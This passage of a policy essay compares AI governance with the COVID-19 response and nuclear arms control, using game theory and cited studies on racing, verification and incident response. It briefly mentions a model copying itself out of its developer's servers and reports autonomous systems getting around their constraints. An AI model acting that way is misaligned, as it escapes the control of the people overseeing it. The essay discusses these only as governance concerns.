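Reaching an agreement might not stop the pressure either. Gan models a pause in which a leading country and its rival stop advancing their AI but keep acquiring chips. The rival starts six months behind. If it cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, which would give the leader time to notice and respond. After two years, the rival would have enough additional chips to catch up in less than six months. As the catch-up time shrank, the leader would have to monitor the rival much more closely, and by about month 19 the monitoring would cost more than the pause was worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to about month 32, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start.

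These dates depend on the assumptions of an illustrative example, including that computing power doubles every six months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that new capacity was doubling every nine months. Slower growth would give the parties more time, but the same problem would remain unless they also limited the supply of chips.

Finally, Shah argued that new diseases will keep emerging, so governments have to limit the damage they do, whereas AI developers can choose not to build or release a dangerous system. Krakovna replied that governments can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah accepted that such measures help, but said that nobody could hope to eliminate the risk with current technology.

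Shah's argument is the stronger one here, since a few developers do decide whether a frontier model exists. But prevention requires them to give up a valuable product before it has harmed anyone, whereas governments in the pandemic could point to full hospitals to justify their measures. Shah's optimism was also limited. He was willing to defend the claim that institutions work well enough to keep the probability of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80 per cent, and probably below 50, because people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if safe AI proved impossible.

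### What rivals have agreed to before

The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties even though they trusted each other very little. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts over a dozen nuclear agreements that require verification and more than 50 years of experience with them. This is a better record of cooperation between rivals than the one from the pandemic, but it is selective because a list of treaties omits the weapons on which states never reached agreement.

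The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging example. An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. Studies that Hatz reviews conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty became possible later, once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance, also helps members with peaceful nuclear energy, which gives them a reason to take part.

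AI only partly meets these conditions. The United States and China may both want to keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists and smaller states, and they could offer others access to safe ones. But because the United States has a large advantage in chips, a freeze could look to China much like the Baruch Plan. A more equal balance of chips might make a freeze fairer but harder to enforce. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind but with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, instead of 12. Governments also agree far less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

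The START treaties, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, are closer to an AI agreement in that they had just two parties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how each side inspected the other's sites, monitored them by satellite and exchanged data. A joint commission settled disputes by consensus. These methods suited missiles, which governments owned and inspectors could count. Inspectors could count AI chips too, but private companies own most of them, and a chip looks the same whether it runs a customer service chatbot or trains a dangerous model.

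A treaty with two parties can also collapse over an unrelated quarrel. The United States and Russia paused inspections under their nuclear arms treaty, New START, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia then refused to resume them and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. A dispute over Taiwan could do the same to an AI agreement between the United States and China.

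The bans on chemical and biological weapons show how important inspection is to enforcement. The body that enforces the chemical ban can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state may not refuse them. The WHO has no comparable power over a country that hides an outbreak. Wasil and colleagues point out that the biological ban has no formal system of inspection. The Soviet Union joined it and then employed over 50,000 people in a biological weapons programme that remained hidden until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

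AI could also have far more strategic value than these weapons did, which is one reason Dasdan judges it a less favourable case than past arms control on most of eight points of comparison. However, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a broad ban on AI is unlikely to succeed, but states could prohibit specific military applications, provided the terms suited each of them and they could verify compliance.

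Even small groups of governments struggled to agree in 2020. The G7 could not issue a joint statement, and a dispute between the United States and China held up the Security Council for months. Any serious agreement on frontier AI would need those same two governments. Anyone who argues that AI is the easier problem has to show that both of them, and the companies that build the technology, would gain more from restraining AI together than from trying to win the race.

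## Views that separate AI's dangers from its advantages

A government that wants to win an AI race may also want to restrain AI, because the term covers hazards that nobody wants, such as loss of control or new biological weapons, as well as capabilities that almost every government wants, such as faster drug discovery, cheaper software and better intelligence.

During the pandemic, governments feared the virus and competed for vaccines. These were separate things, so a country could give away vaccines without spreading the disease. With AI, the same model can be both what governments fear and what they compete for.

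Some writers start with AI's hazards, compare it to a pathogen, and propose ways to detect and contain it. Others start with its advantages. They treat AI as a strategic asset, a technology so important to wealth or military power that states will not leave it to the market, and they want their own country to lead. COVID-19 is a natural precedent for the first group, but it is less useful to the second because, unlike AI, the virus was something nobody wanted.

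### AI risk as a pathogen

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, makes the comparison with disease most directly. The article followed a September summit at which the American and Chinese leaders endorsed a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Yang thinks commentators were wrong to judge this channel against the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline suits nuclear weapons because only a handful of states own them and keep them in known places under a chain of command, but most AI risk lacks these features.

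Yang's evidence is how quickly AI crosses borders. OpenRouter is an online marketplace that gives developers access to many models. Chinese models handled a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 and a majority by September, including about two-thirds of the traffic from poorer regions. American companies also use Chinese models. Tech Policy Press's *How the US and China Can Step Back* cites an analyst's finding that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, so an American ban would disrupt American firms.

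The first people to notice a dangerous flaw in a widely used model might be engineers at a bank in Brazil, and neither official on the hotline would know about it. Yang therefore wants an early-warning system modelled on disease surveillance, in which health agencies collect reports of unusual cases from many clinics and laboratories and look for a pattern before anyone has declared a crisis.

OpenRouter's figures show that ordinary capabilities spread quickly, but they are weaker evidence about the most dangerous capabilities, which developers may keep to themselves for a time. The analogy is also weaker for containment than for detection, because few people want to keep an infection, whereas a company that depends on a cheap and useful model has a reason to keep running it after a warning.

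Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes in more detail what a response would require. Leading developers publish safety policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they will take if they find them. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and leave out how organisations would act together if prevention failed. For example, existing policies have no clear trigger for a case in which a model copies itself out of its developer's servers but cannot improve itself further.

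Mengesha borrows from other fields that prepare for rare disasters. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for passing on warnings, which gives everyone the same information early in a crisis. Nuclear safety has a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so officials do not have to argue about terms during an emergency. For AI, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work as follows:

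1. An independent panel chooses a set of possible emergencies.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps.
4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios to add or revise.

For the escaped model, the comparison might show that the developer expects the cloud company to shut down the affected machines, while the cloud company plans to wait for the developer's instructions. They could easily settle this beforehand. Companies with good plans could earn access to public computing power, and a company that failed to follow its own plan could forfeit a bond.

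One advantage of the registry is that its members need not agree on how likely a catastrophe is. They also share plans, which reveal much less than model weights or training methods would. But Mengesha acknowledges that AI incidents are harder to classify than outbreaks, since a cyberattack could cause a biological accident if it disabled a laboratory's safety systems. Health and nuclear agencies also had decades to learn from experience. Companies prefer to keep their intentions vague to preserve their bargaining power.

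The registry would be easiest to set up within one country, where a public authority can reward and penalise companies. No authority has that power over both the United States and China, just as the WHO had no such power over governments in 2020.

### AI safety as a global public good

If AI's hazards resemble a disease, protection from them might be a public good, like the eradication of smallpox. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues consider this idea, without fully endorsing it, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). A company that makes its models safer bears the cost itself, but much of the benefit goes to others, so companies and governments have a reason to free ride.

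The paper separates the goal of avoiding an AI catastrophe from the means of reaching it. If the world avoided one, nobody could keep a country from benefiting. But those who have the computing power, specialist staff and confidential methods that help prevent a catastrophe can withhold them.

The paper also describes three ways of supplying a public good, and free riding does different amounts of damage in each:

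- **Combined effort:** everyone's contributions add up, as with shared safety standards. Each free rider makes the total a little smaller.
- **Weakest link:** the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. Disease surveillance is the usual example, and an unsafe AI developer anywhere might similarly endanger everyone.
- **Best shot:** one breakthrough protects everyone, such as a reliable way of proving that a system will behave as intended. Free riding hardly matters if someone makes the breakthrough and shares it.

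A powerful state might pay for a public good alone, out of self-interest, because its own gains would cover the whole cost. The United States, for example, could fund AI safety research to protect Americans, and other countries would benefit as well.

Blomquist and colleagues see three difficulties, one of which is that calling safety a global responsibility may let the few companies and states that build frontier AI avoid responsibility for their own products. Sharing responsibility among all countries makes less sense for AI than for pandemics, because most countries cannot build a frontier model.

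Safety rules also raise a problem of fairness, because poorer countries may fear that the rules will slow their access to a technology they need for development. They had a similar fear about limits on carbon emissions, which the UN climate convention addressed with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Supporters of strict rules sometimes reply that safe AI will eventually make everyone richer, but a government without a say in those rules has little reason to rely on that promise.

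The remaining difficulty is that some safety research also makes AI more capable, a problem with no close counterpart in public health. The paper calls this the "safety-capability paradox".

### When sharing safety means sharing capability

Blomquist and colleagues sort safety work by how easily developers can separate it from work on capability.

| Easier to separate | Harder to separate |
|---|---|
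| Tools that detect harmful or discriminatory output | Research on making AI systems follow human intentions |
| Standard tests of a model's safety | Tests that depend on advanced AI reasoning |
| Plans for responding to incidents | Changes that make a model more reliable |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Methods of supervising AI that also improve its general abilities |

AI's dangers and advantages are not always easy to separate. The paper counts tools for auditing and explaining a model's behaviour as separable from the dangers, but it also warns that understanding models better could help developers build riskier ones.

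Training with human feedback shows why some techniques are hard to separate. A developer asks a model for several answers to the same question, and people rank them. A second model learns to predict the rankings. The developer then adjusts the first model until it produces answers the second one scores highly. If people rank refusals above instructions for making a weapon, the first model learns to refuse.

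The same procedure makes a model much more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Suppose an American company had kept this method secret and then given it to a Chinese company to make Chinese models safer. The Chinese company would need the whole procedure, including the step that turns rankings into changes in the model. Its staff could then rank answers by the quality of their computer code or military advice. The American company could not share only the part that teaches refusal, because the method has no separate part for that. The method is already public, but a new technique could raise the same problem.

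Some exchanges may still do more good than harm. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. But there is no agreed way to measure either gain. Companies can also present advances in capability as safety research, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing".

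Testing raises a similar problem, since working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan suggests that the two governments discuss their general approaches to testing if the details are too sensitive to share. This would be safer, but they would probably learn less.

### AI as an asset to be won

People who put the technological lead first have three main arguments, and none of them requires indifference to the hazards.

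Delaying AI also delays its benefits. Suppose that AI-designed medicines would prevent 100,000 deaths a year. A two-year pause would then result in 200,000 more deaths. To save more lives than that on average, the pause would have to cut the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by more than 0.2 percentage points. Someone who thinks that such a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that a pause would not prevent it, can reasonably oppose the pause.

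A rival's lead could also be dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* lists advantages the first country with superintelligence might gain, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, better drones and stronger missile defences. If these advantages were large enough, a government that slowed down alone could leave its citizens defenceless against a rival.

Finally, the leading country may be best placed to be careful. A country that is 12 months ahead can spend four months on extra testing and still be eight months ahead, whereas a country with a one-month lead would fall behind if it did the same. On this view, a large American lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners.

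The US administration made several versions of these arguments in 2026. In February, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried to shift the conversation about AI "from safety to opportunity", according to *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI" because AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies.

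In June the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead, which he ranked above the risks to safety or jobs. He added that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was in the lead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Bessent therefore sees the lead as bargaining power as well as an advantage in the race.

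In September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, President Trump accepted the need for some regulation but blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that he said would not happen. He also argued that winning would help address the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

Winning the AI race would protect the United States from some dangers, such as Chinese military superiority, but would do much less to prevent an accident in an American system. Chen (2026) makes this objection in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, arguing that shared risks would remain even if one country won. China has an interest in American restraint while it is behind, but that does not make the objection wrong.

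The argument that whoever leads in AI can be cautious has a different weakness; it holds only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead. When a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way. A government that wants to protect every month of its lead will be no more careful than one in a close race.

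Critics also question where the idea of a race came from. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies promoted it because it served their interests. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, the head of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America had to win "the AI War". The companies' interest in the idea is a reason to check their claims, but two governments can still be in a race that companies encouraged for profit. Commercial interest also does little to explain why some of the industry's leaders later asked to slow down.

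In practice, the administration is willing to reduce the risks of AI as long as the United States keeps its lead. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises a June executive order that tells federal agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced AI. The order also aims to protect American technological advantages from foreign adversaries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, by November, Bessent expected to exchange good model-testing practices with China.

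### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a scholarly case against slowing AI down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but gradually and stayed under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the difference between inventing a technology and adopting it. A company can release a better model in a few months, but a hospital needs much longer to retrain its staff, change its procedures and satisfy its regulators. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They therefore expect AI's largest effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

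They also think that ordinary precautions can manage most of the risks. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would rely more on email filters and other defences outside the model. They would rather make society resilient in this way than restrict who can have powerful AI, partly because restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies.

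If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the comparison with a pandemic is misleading, because governments will have far more time to respond to AI than they had with COVID-19. But their argument also weakens the case for racing to build AI first. If a country benefits from AI mainly by adopting it well, a lead of a few months in building models will matter little. A government cannot easily argue both that AI is too ordinary to be very dangerous and that whoever builds it first will dominate the world.

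Events in 2026 challenge the more reassuring parts of this view. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point to incidents in which OpenAI's autonomous systems got around their constraints (*The US and China cannot slow the AI race*, University of Technology Sydney, 2026). Hospitals may adopt AI slowly, but an attacker does not need a regulator's approval, and an AI agent can cause harm during a test, before anyone has adopted it. The incidents show that slow adoption is not enough protection. Better security might have prevented them, however, and they do not show that AI will escape human control altogether.

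### Where governments can and cannot separate the two

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the United States and China should separate the governance of AI's risks from competition over its capabilities. It concedes that this is not easy. The difficulty depends on the hazard.

Nuclear launch decisions are a case where AI's dangers can be separated from its advantages. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and both could continue to use AI where they valued it, in intelligence, planning and other weapons.

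This agreement was still difficult to reach. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it took more than a year to negotiate. It also has no system of verification. Separating a hazard from an advantage removes one reason to refuse an agreement, but governments may still distrust each other or move slowly.

AI's dangers can't be separated from its advantages when it comes to finding flaws in software. Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed governments and businesses because it was extraordinarily good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. A bank wants this skill to repair its software before criminals use the same skill to break in. Intelligence agencies may want it for both defence and espionage. Banning the skill by treaty would take away a valuable defence, but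 sharing it would arm potential attackers.

Governments might still cooperate over the consequences. In *The Global AI Threat Has Arrived*, S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang imagine an AI-enabled cyberattack that stops Chinese factories, much as the COVID-19 lockdowns did. Other countries would soon run short of medicines and industrial parts, and prices would rise. They argue that this prospect gives both powers a strong incentive to negotiate. That is plausible, but fear of shortages did not stop governments from banning exports of medical goods in 2020.

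Zhang and Du propose cooperation on containing these incidents, which would not require either country to slow down or share its frontier models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American proposal for an alert channel took a similar approach by leaving out controls on chip exports. But an alert that explains how an AI agent broke into a network could teach a rival to do the same, and one that discloses only that an attack is under way may be too vague to help.

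## Whether wanting the technology changes the game

A government gained no new power by letting COVID-19 spread, but it might gain better software, weapons and intelligence by breaking an AI agreement. Game theory can help work out how much this temptation matters. A game sets out what each side can do and what it gains or loses from each combination of choices. In each of the two games below, two states choose once and at the same time. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

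### A game of containment

Suppose two neighbouring states must each decide whether to contain an outbreak. Containing it lowers a state's payoff by 1 unit. If both states contain it, each also gains 5 units, for a net gain of 4. If only one does, the disease comes back across the border and that state loses 1 unit. If neither does, both get 0.

This is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to. If a state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its neighbour will contain, its expected gain from containing is 2.5 units (half of 5) minus the cost of 1, or 1.5 units. Containment is worth trying whenever that chance exceeds 20 per cent.

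Now suppose a state can instead shield itself, by closing its borders and buying up vaccines, for a guaranteed net gain of 2. The expected gain from containment must now exceed 2 rather than 0, so the state will contain only if it thinks its neighbour is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. Both would still be better off containing together, but a government that thinks its neighbour is 50 per cent likely to contain, and would have contained before, now shields itself.

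Welsh argues that rich countries believed they were in roughly this position in 2020. A poor neighbour without a shield then also has little reason to contain the outbreak, since it would lose 1 and gain nothing. States can therefore fail to cooperate against a harm that none of them wants, even when none gains from another's failure.

### A game of racing

In the second game, two rival states can each race to build advanced AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one races alone, it gains 4 and its rival loses 4. If both race, these gains and losses cancel out. But racing can cause a disaster in which each state loses 100, whichever is responsible. The probability of disaster is q1 if one state races and q2 if both do.

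If its rival holds back, a state that races gains 4 but takes on an expected loss of 100 times q1, the probability of a disaster when only one state races. Racing is therefore the better choice if q1 is below 4 per cent. If its rival races, a state that holds back loses 4 and still faces the probability q1 of a disaster. Joining the race avoids the loss of 4 but raises the probability of a disaster to q2, so joining is the better choice if q2 minus q1 is below 4 percentage points.

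The table gives a state's expected payoff under four beliefs about the danger. If both hold back, the payoff is always 0.

| Danger if one races, if both race | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3% | 3 | −5 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5%, 8% | −1 | −9 | −8 | Stag hunt |
| 5%, 12% | −1 | −9 | −12 | Both hold back |
| 1%, 8% | 3 | −5 | −8 | Chicken |

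With dangers of 1 and 3 per cent, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, and each can expect to lose 3, although each would have had 0 if both had held back. A promise to hold back would be worth little here without some way to detect and punish cheating.

With dangers of 5 and 8 per cent, neither state wants to race alone or hold back alone. Each will hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. The threshold in the outbreak was only 20 per cent. It is higher here because a state that wrongly trusts its rival loses its position as well as its effort.

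If a second racer raises the danger sharply, for example from 5 to 12 per cent, each state holds back even if the other races. The states then need only a shared understanding of the danger, not a treaty.

The last case is a game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Racing is fairly safe if only one state does it, but not if both do, so each state wants to be the only one that races. A state will race if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. A convincing promise of restraint can therefore encourage the other side to race, whereas in a stag hunt it would encourage the other side to hold back too.

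The prize is the same in all four cases, so any difference in the game the states are playing comes from beliefs about danger. The size of the prize can also change the game. If a lone racer gained 8 and its rival lost 8, all four cases would become prisoner's dilemmas.

The two governments may also read the evidence differently, and one that thinks the dangers are small is enough to start a race the other would have avoided. Suppose one believes the dangers are 1 and 3 per cent, and the other 5 and 8. The first will race whatever the second does. Knowing this, the second will race too, because it would rather lose 8 than 9.

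Some researchers assign a different game to each AI problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in such games, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These labels are a convenient starting point, but the table suggests that the label for a capability race should depend on how dangerous the players think the race is.

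*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument about superintelligence. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 per cent. At that point, a 10 per cent chance of losing 9 cancels a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1. If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. One reader objected that leaders may value winning more than this assumes, for example if they hope superintelligence will save them from dying of old age. A larger prize would raise the threshold.

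### Outbreaks, vaccines and AI as different kinds of problem

Three older classifications help to explain why these games differ, and they also show where vaccines fit.

In *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982), the political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished dilemmas of common interests from dilemmas of common aversions. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the prisoner's dilemma, states would all prefer the same outcome but each has a reason to cheat, so they need to define cheating and watch for it. In a dilemma of common aversions, they want to avoid the same outcome but have to agree on how. Once drivers have settled on one side of the road, for example, few want to use the other. The game of chicken is another example, though agreement is harder because each player wants the other to give way.

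In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts public goods by what states must do to supply them. His types include the weakest-link and best-shot goods that Blomquist and colleagues apply to AI safety, as well as mutual restraint, which states supply by not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Restraint need not cost money, but it requires each state to give up an advantage. Rich countries can improve a weak link by paying for laboratories and clinics, but similar funding would do little to persuade a superpower that it can safely hold back.

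Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who study technology and international politics, ask instead when a government will treat something as a strategic asset. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), they argue that an asset is strategic if it is important, if private companies and buyers would not take its wider effects on the country into account, and if those effects fall mainly on one nation and not also on its rivals. Ding and Dafoe multiply these three factors, so an asset that lacks any one of them is not strategic. Bread, for example, is vital but not strategic in normal times, because a government can leave it to bakers.

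| | Outbreak control | Vaccines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Between the two types: nobody gains by cheating, but each state needs confidence in the others | Common interest in open supply, with a temptation to hoard | Common interest if the danger seems small; common aversion if two racers seem much worse than one |
| Barrett | Weakest link | Best shot for the discovery; the doses are scarce and not a public good | Mutual restraint among the leaders; weakest link if any careless developer could cause a disaster |
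| Ding and Dafoe | Important, but much of the benefit goes abroad | Strategic while doses are scarce | Strategic on all three counts |

Vaccines are the part of the pandemic that most resembles AI, because governments competed for them. Welsh sees the same competition in the earlier response to H5N1 bird flu, over goods that states did not regard as truly public. But a country that had vaccinated its population had little use for more doses and nothing to fear from a vaccinated neighbour, whereas a country with powerful AI can use it to build still better AI, and its neighbour's AI may be a threat.

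For AI, the weakest link may be the least cautious developer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several actors can take a risky step alone. If ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their judgements are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead, which would be enough to cause disaster even if the other nine held back.

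### Relative gains

The analysis so far has assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. A government that fears its rival may also care about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with that rival. Relative gains matter a great deal when one state could use its advantage to coerce the other, but hardly at all when the two are trading bananas.

Suppose each state counts its rival's gains as losses to itself, and its rival's losses as gains, at half their value. In the AI game, a lone racer then values success at 6, which is its own gain of 4 plus half of its rival's loss. A disaster lowers its payoff by only 50, because the damage to its rival offsets half of its own. The thresholds for racing rise from 4 per cent to 12 per cent. All four cases in the earlier table become prisoner's dilemmas, including the one in which both states held back without a treaty. A state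 that cared only about the gap between itself and its rival would ignore the disaster, because it would hurt both equally.

The same change alters the outbreak game less. It remains a stag hunt, but each state would need to see at least a 40 per cent chance, up from 20, that its neighbour will contain the outbreak before doing so itself. Rivalry makes both states more cautious, but it gives neither a reason to prefer failure, because success leaves neither ahead of the other.

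In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), the political scientist Duncan Snidal found that relative gains do the most damage to cooperation when there are only two rivals. Suppose a deal gives one state 3 units and its partner 5. If they are the only two powers, the first falls behind by 2. If there are eight other comparable powers outside the deal, the other nine states gain only about 0.6 on average. The first state has then pulled ahead of most of its competitors, so it has reason to sign even though its partner gained more.

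This result is evidence against the idea that AI is the easier problem because an agreement needs few parties. Each party has less reason to cheat in a smaller group, but when there are only two, each compares itself with a single rival, and every concession benefits that rival. Adding dozens of countries without frontier AI would do little to solve this, since neither superpower compares itself with them.

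### Whether a greater danger makes states hold back

More detailed models let states differ in ability, choose how careful to be, or respond to each other over time. The researchers who build them disagree about whether a large shared danger is enough to stop a race.

Most of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a level of capability by chance and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster.

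The danger rises with enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing. It falls if capability varies so widely that skimping on safety gains a team little. Adding teams usually increases the danger. For example, suppose capability can range from 0 to 2, enmity is at its highest and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues' equations give no chance of disaster with two teams and a 60 per cent chance with five.

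Their model assumes that, at the highest level of enmity, a team regards a rival's success as exactly as bad as a disaster, which makes racing more likely. The model therefore excludes bitter rivals who would still much rather lose than cause a disaster. Many later writers allow for such rivals, and some conclude that the two sides could restrain themselves.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that supporters of racing often make: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. It argues that, on these assumptions, a race would make both a great-power war and loss of control more likely, so the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match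 people at most mental work. In its example, each side gets 5 units if neither races, while a lone racer gets 3 and the other side gets nothing. These numbers illustrate the argument but do not test it. If a lone racer would get 6 instead, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) try to avoid taking a side in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. In their model, exactly one of two countries will build AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, both are likely to accelerate. If the risks are greater, cooperation becomes stable, though both may still accelerate because each fears that the other will. Root (2026), also writing for RAND, similarly concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on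 the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation as they build up over time.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before states will pause. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause work on superintelligence, and a state that pauses may still develop it first. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while one that paused succeeds safely. The researchers set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe against it.

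For evenly matched rivals in a contest where the winner takes everything, and where a small lead counts for a lot, their formulas give the following results:

- If a catastrophe would cost less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and each pauses only if it trusts the other to.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

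When the states are less sure that a lead will decide the race, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side expects to gain as much by hurrying.

Another possible outcome of an uneven contest is that the leader pauses while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The leader is then confident enough to pause even if its rival races, and the laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. This result weakens the hope that a country with a large lead can make the race safe by slowing down.

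Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. They argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, when governments held the first AI safety summits and founded institutes to test AI. Their argument fits less well with the US administration in 2026, which rejected global governance of AI and was more concerned about falling behind China than about safety risks.

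Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the opposite view that even an enormous danger will not stop a race already under way. Tan assumes that the rival will keep going, that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, and that a disaster would ruin both sides. A state then faces the same danger whether or not it stays in the race, so only the prize affects its decision.

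The game with payoffs of 4 and 100 can produce the same result. Suppose that the danger is 50 per cent whether one state races or both do. A state whose rival is racing then does better to join, because joining adds no danger and avoids a loss of 4. Yet neither state would want to start the race, because racing alone would bring an expected loss of 46. Tan therefore disagrees with Abraham and colleagues less than it seems, since they ask whether two states will begin to race, while Tan asks whether one of them will stop when it expects the other to continue.

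Tan suggests that governments could change the payoffs by making developers liable for the damage that unsafe AI causes, or by requiring the winner to share its gains. Tan thinks liability could deter developers beforehand, even though nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Sharing the gains addresses the desire for the technology more directly, since it reduces both what the winner gets and what the loser has to fear. But it requires the winner to keep its promise after becoming powerful enough to break it.

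*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance and can react to each other. A safety threshold rises at a steady pace, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability passes it. The paper compares two patterns of behaviour, racing and keeping pace with safety. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is moderate, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. If it is high, only keeping pace is stable. In one example with a moderate risk, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced, a small loss but enough to make slowing down alone irrational.

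Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress in safety favours restraint, because firms then give up less growth by advancing only as fast as safety does. They built the model for companies but think it might apply to the United States and China.

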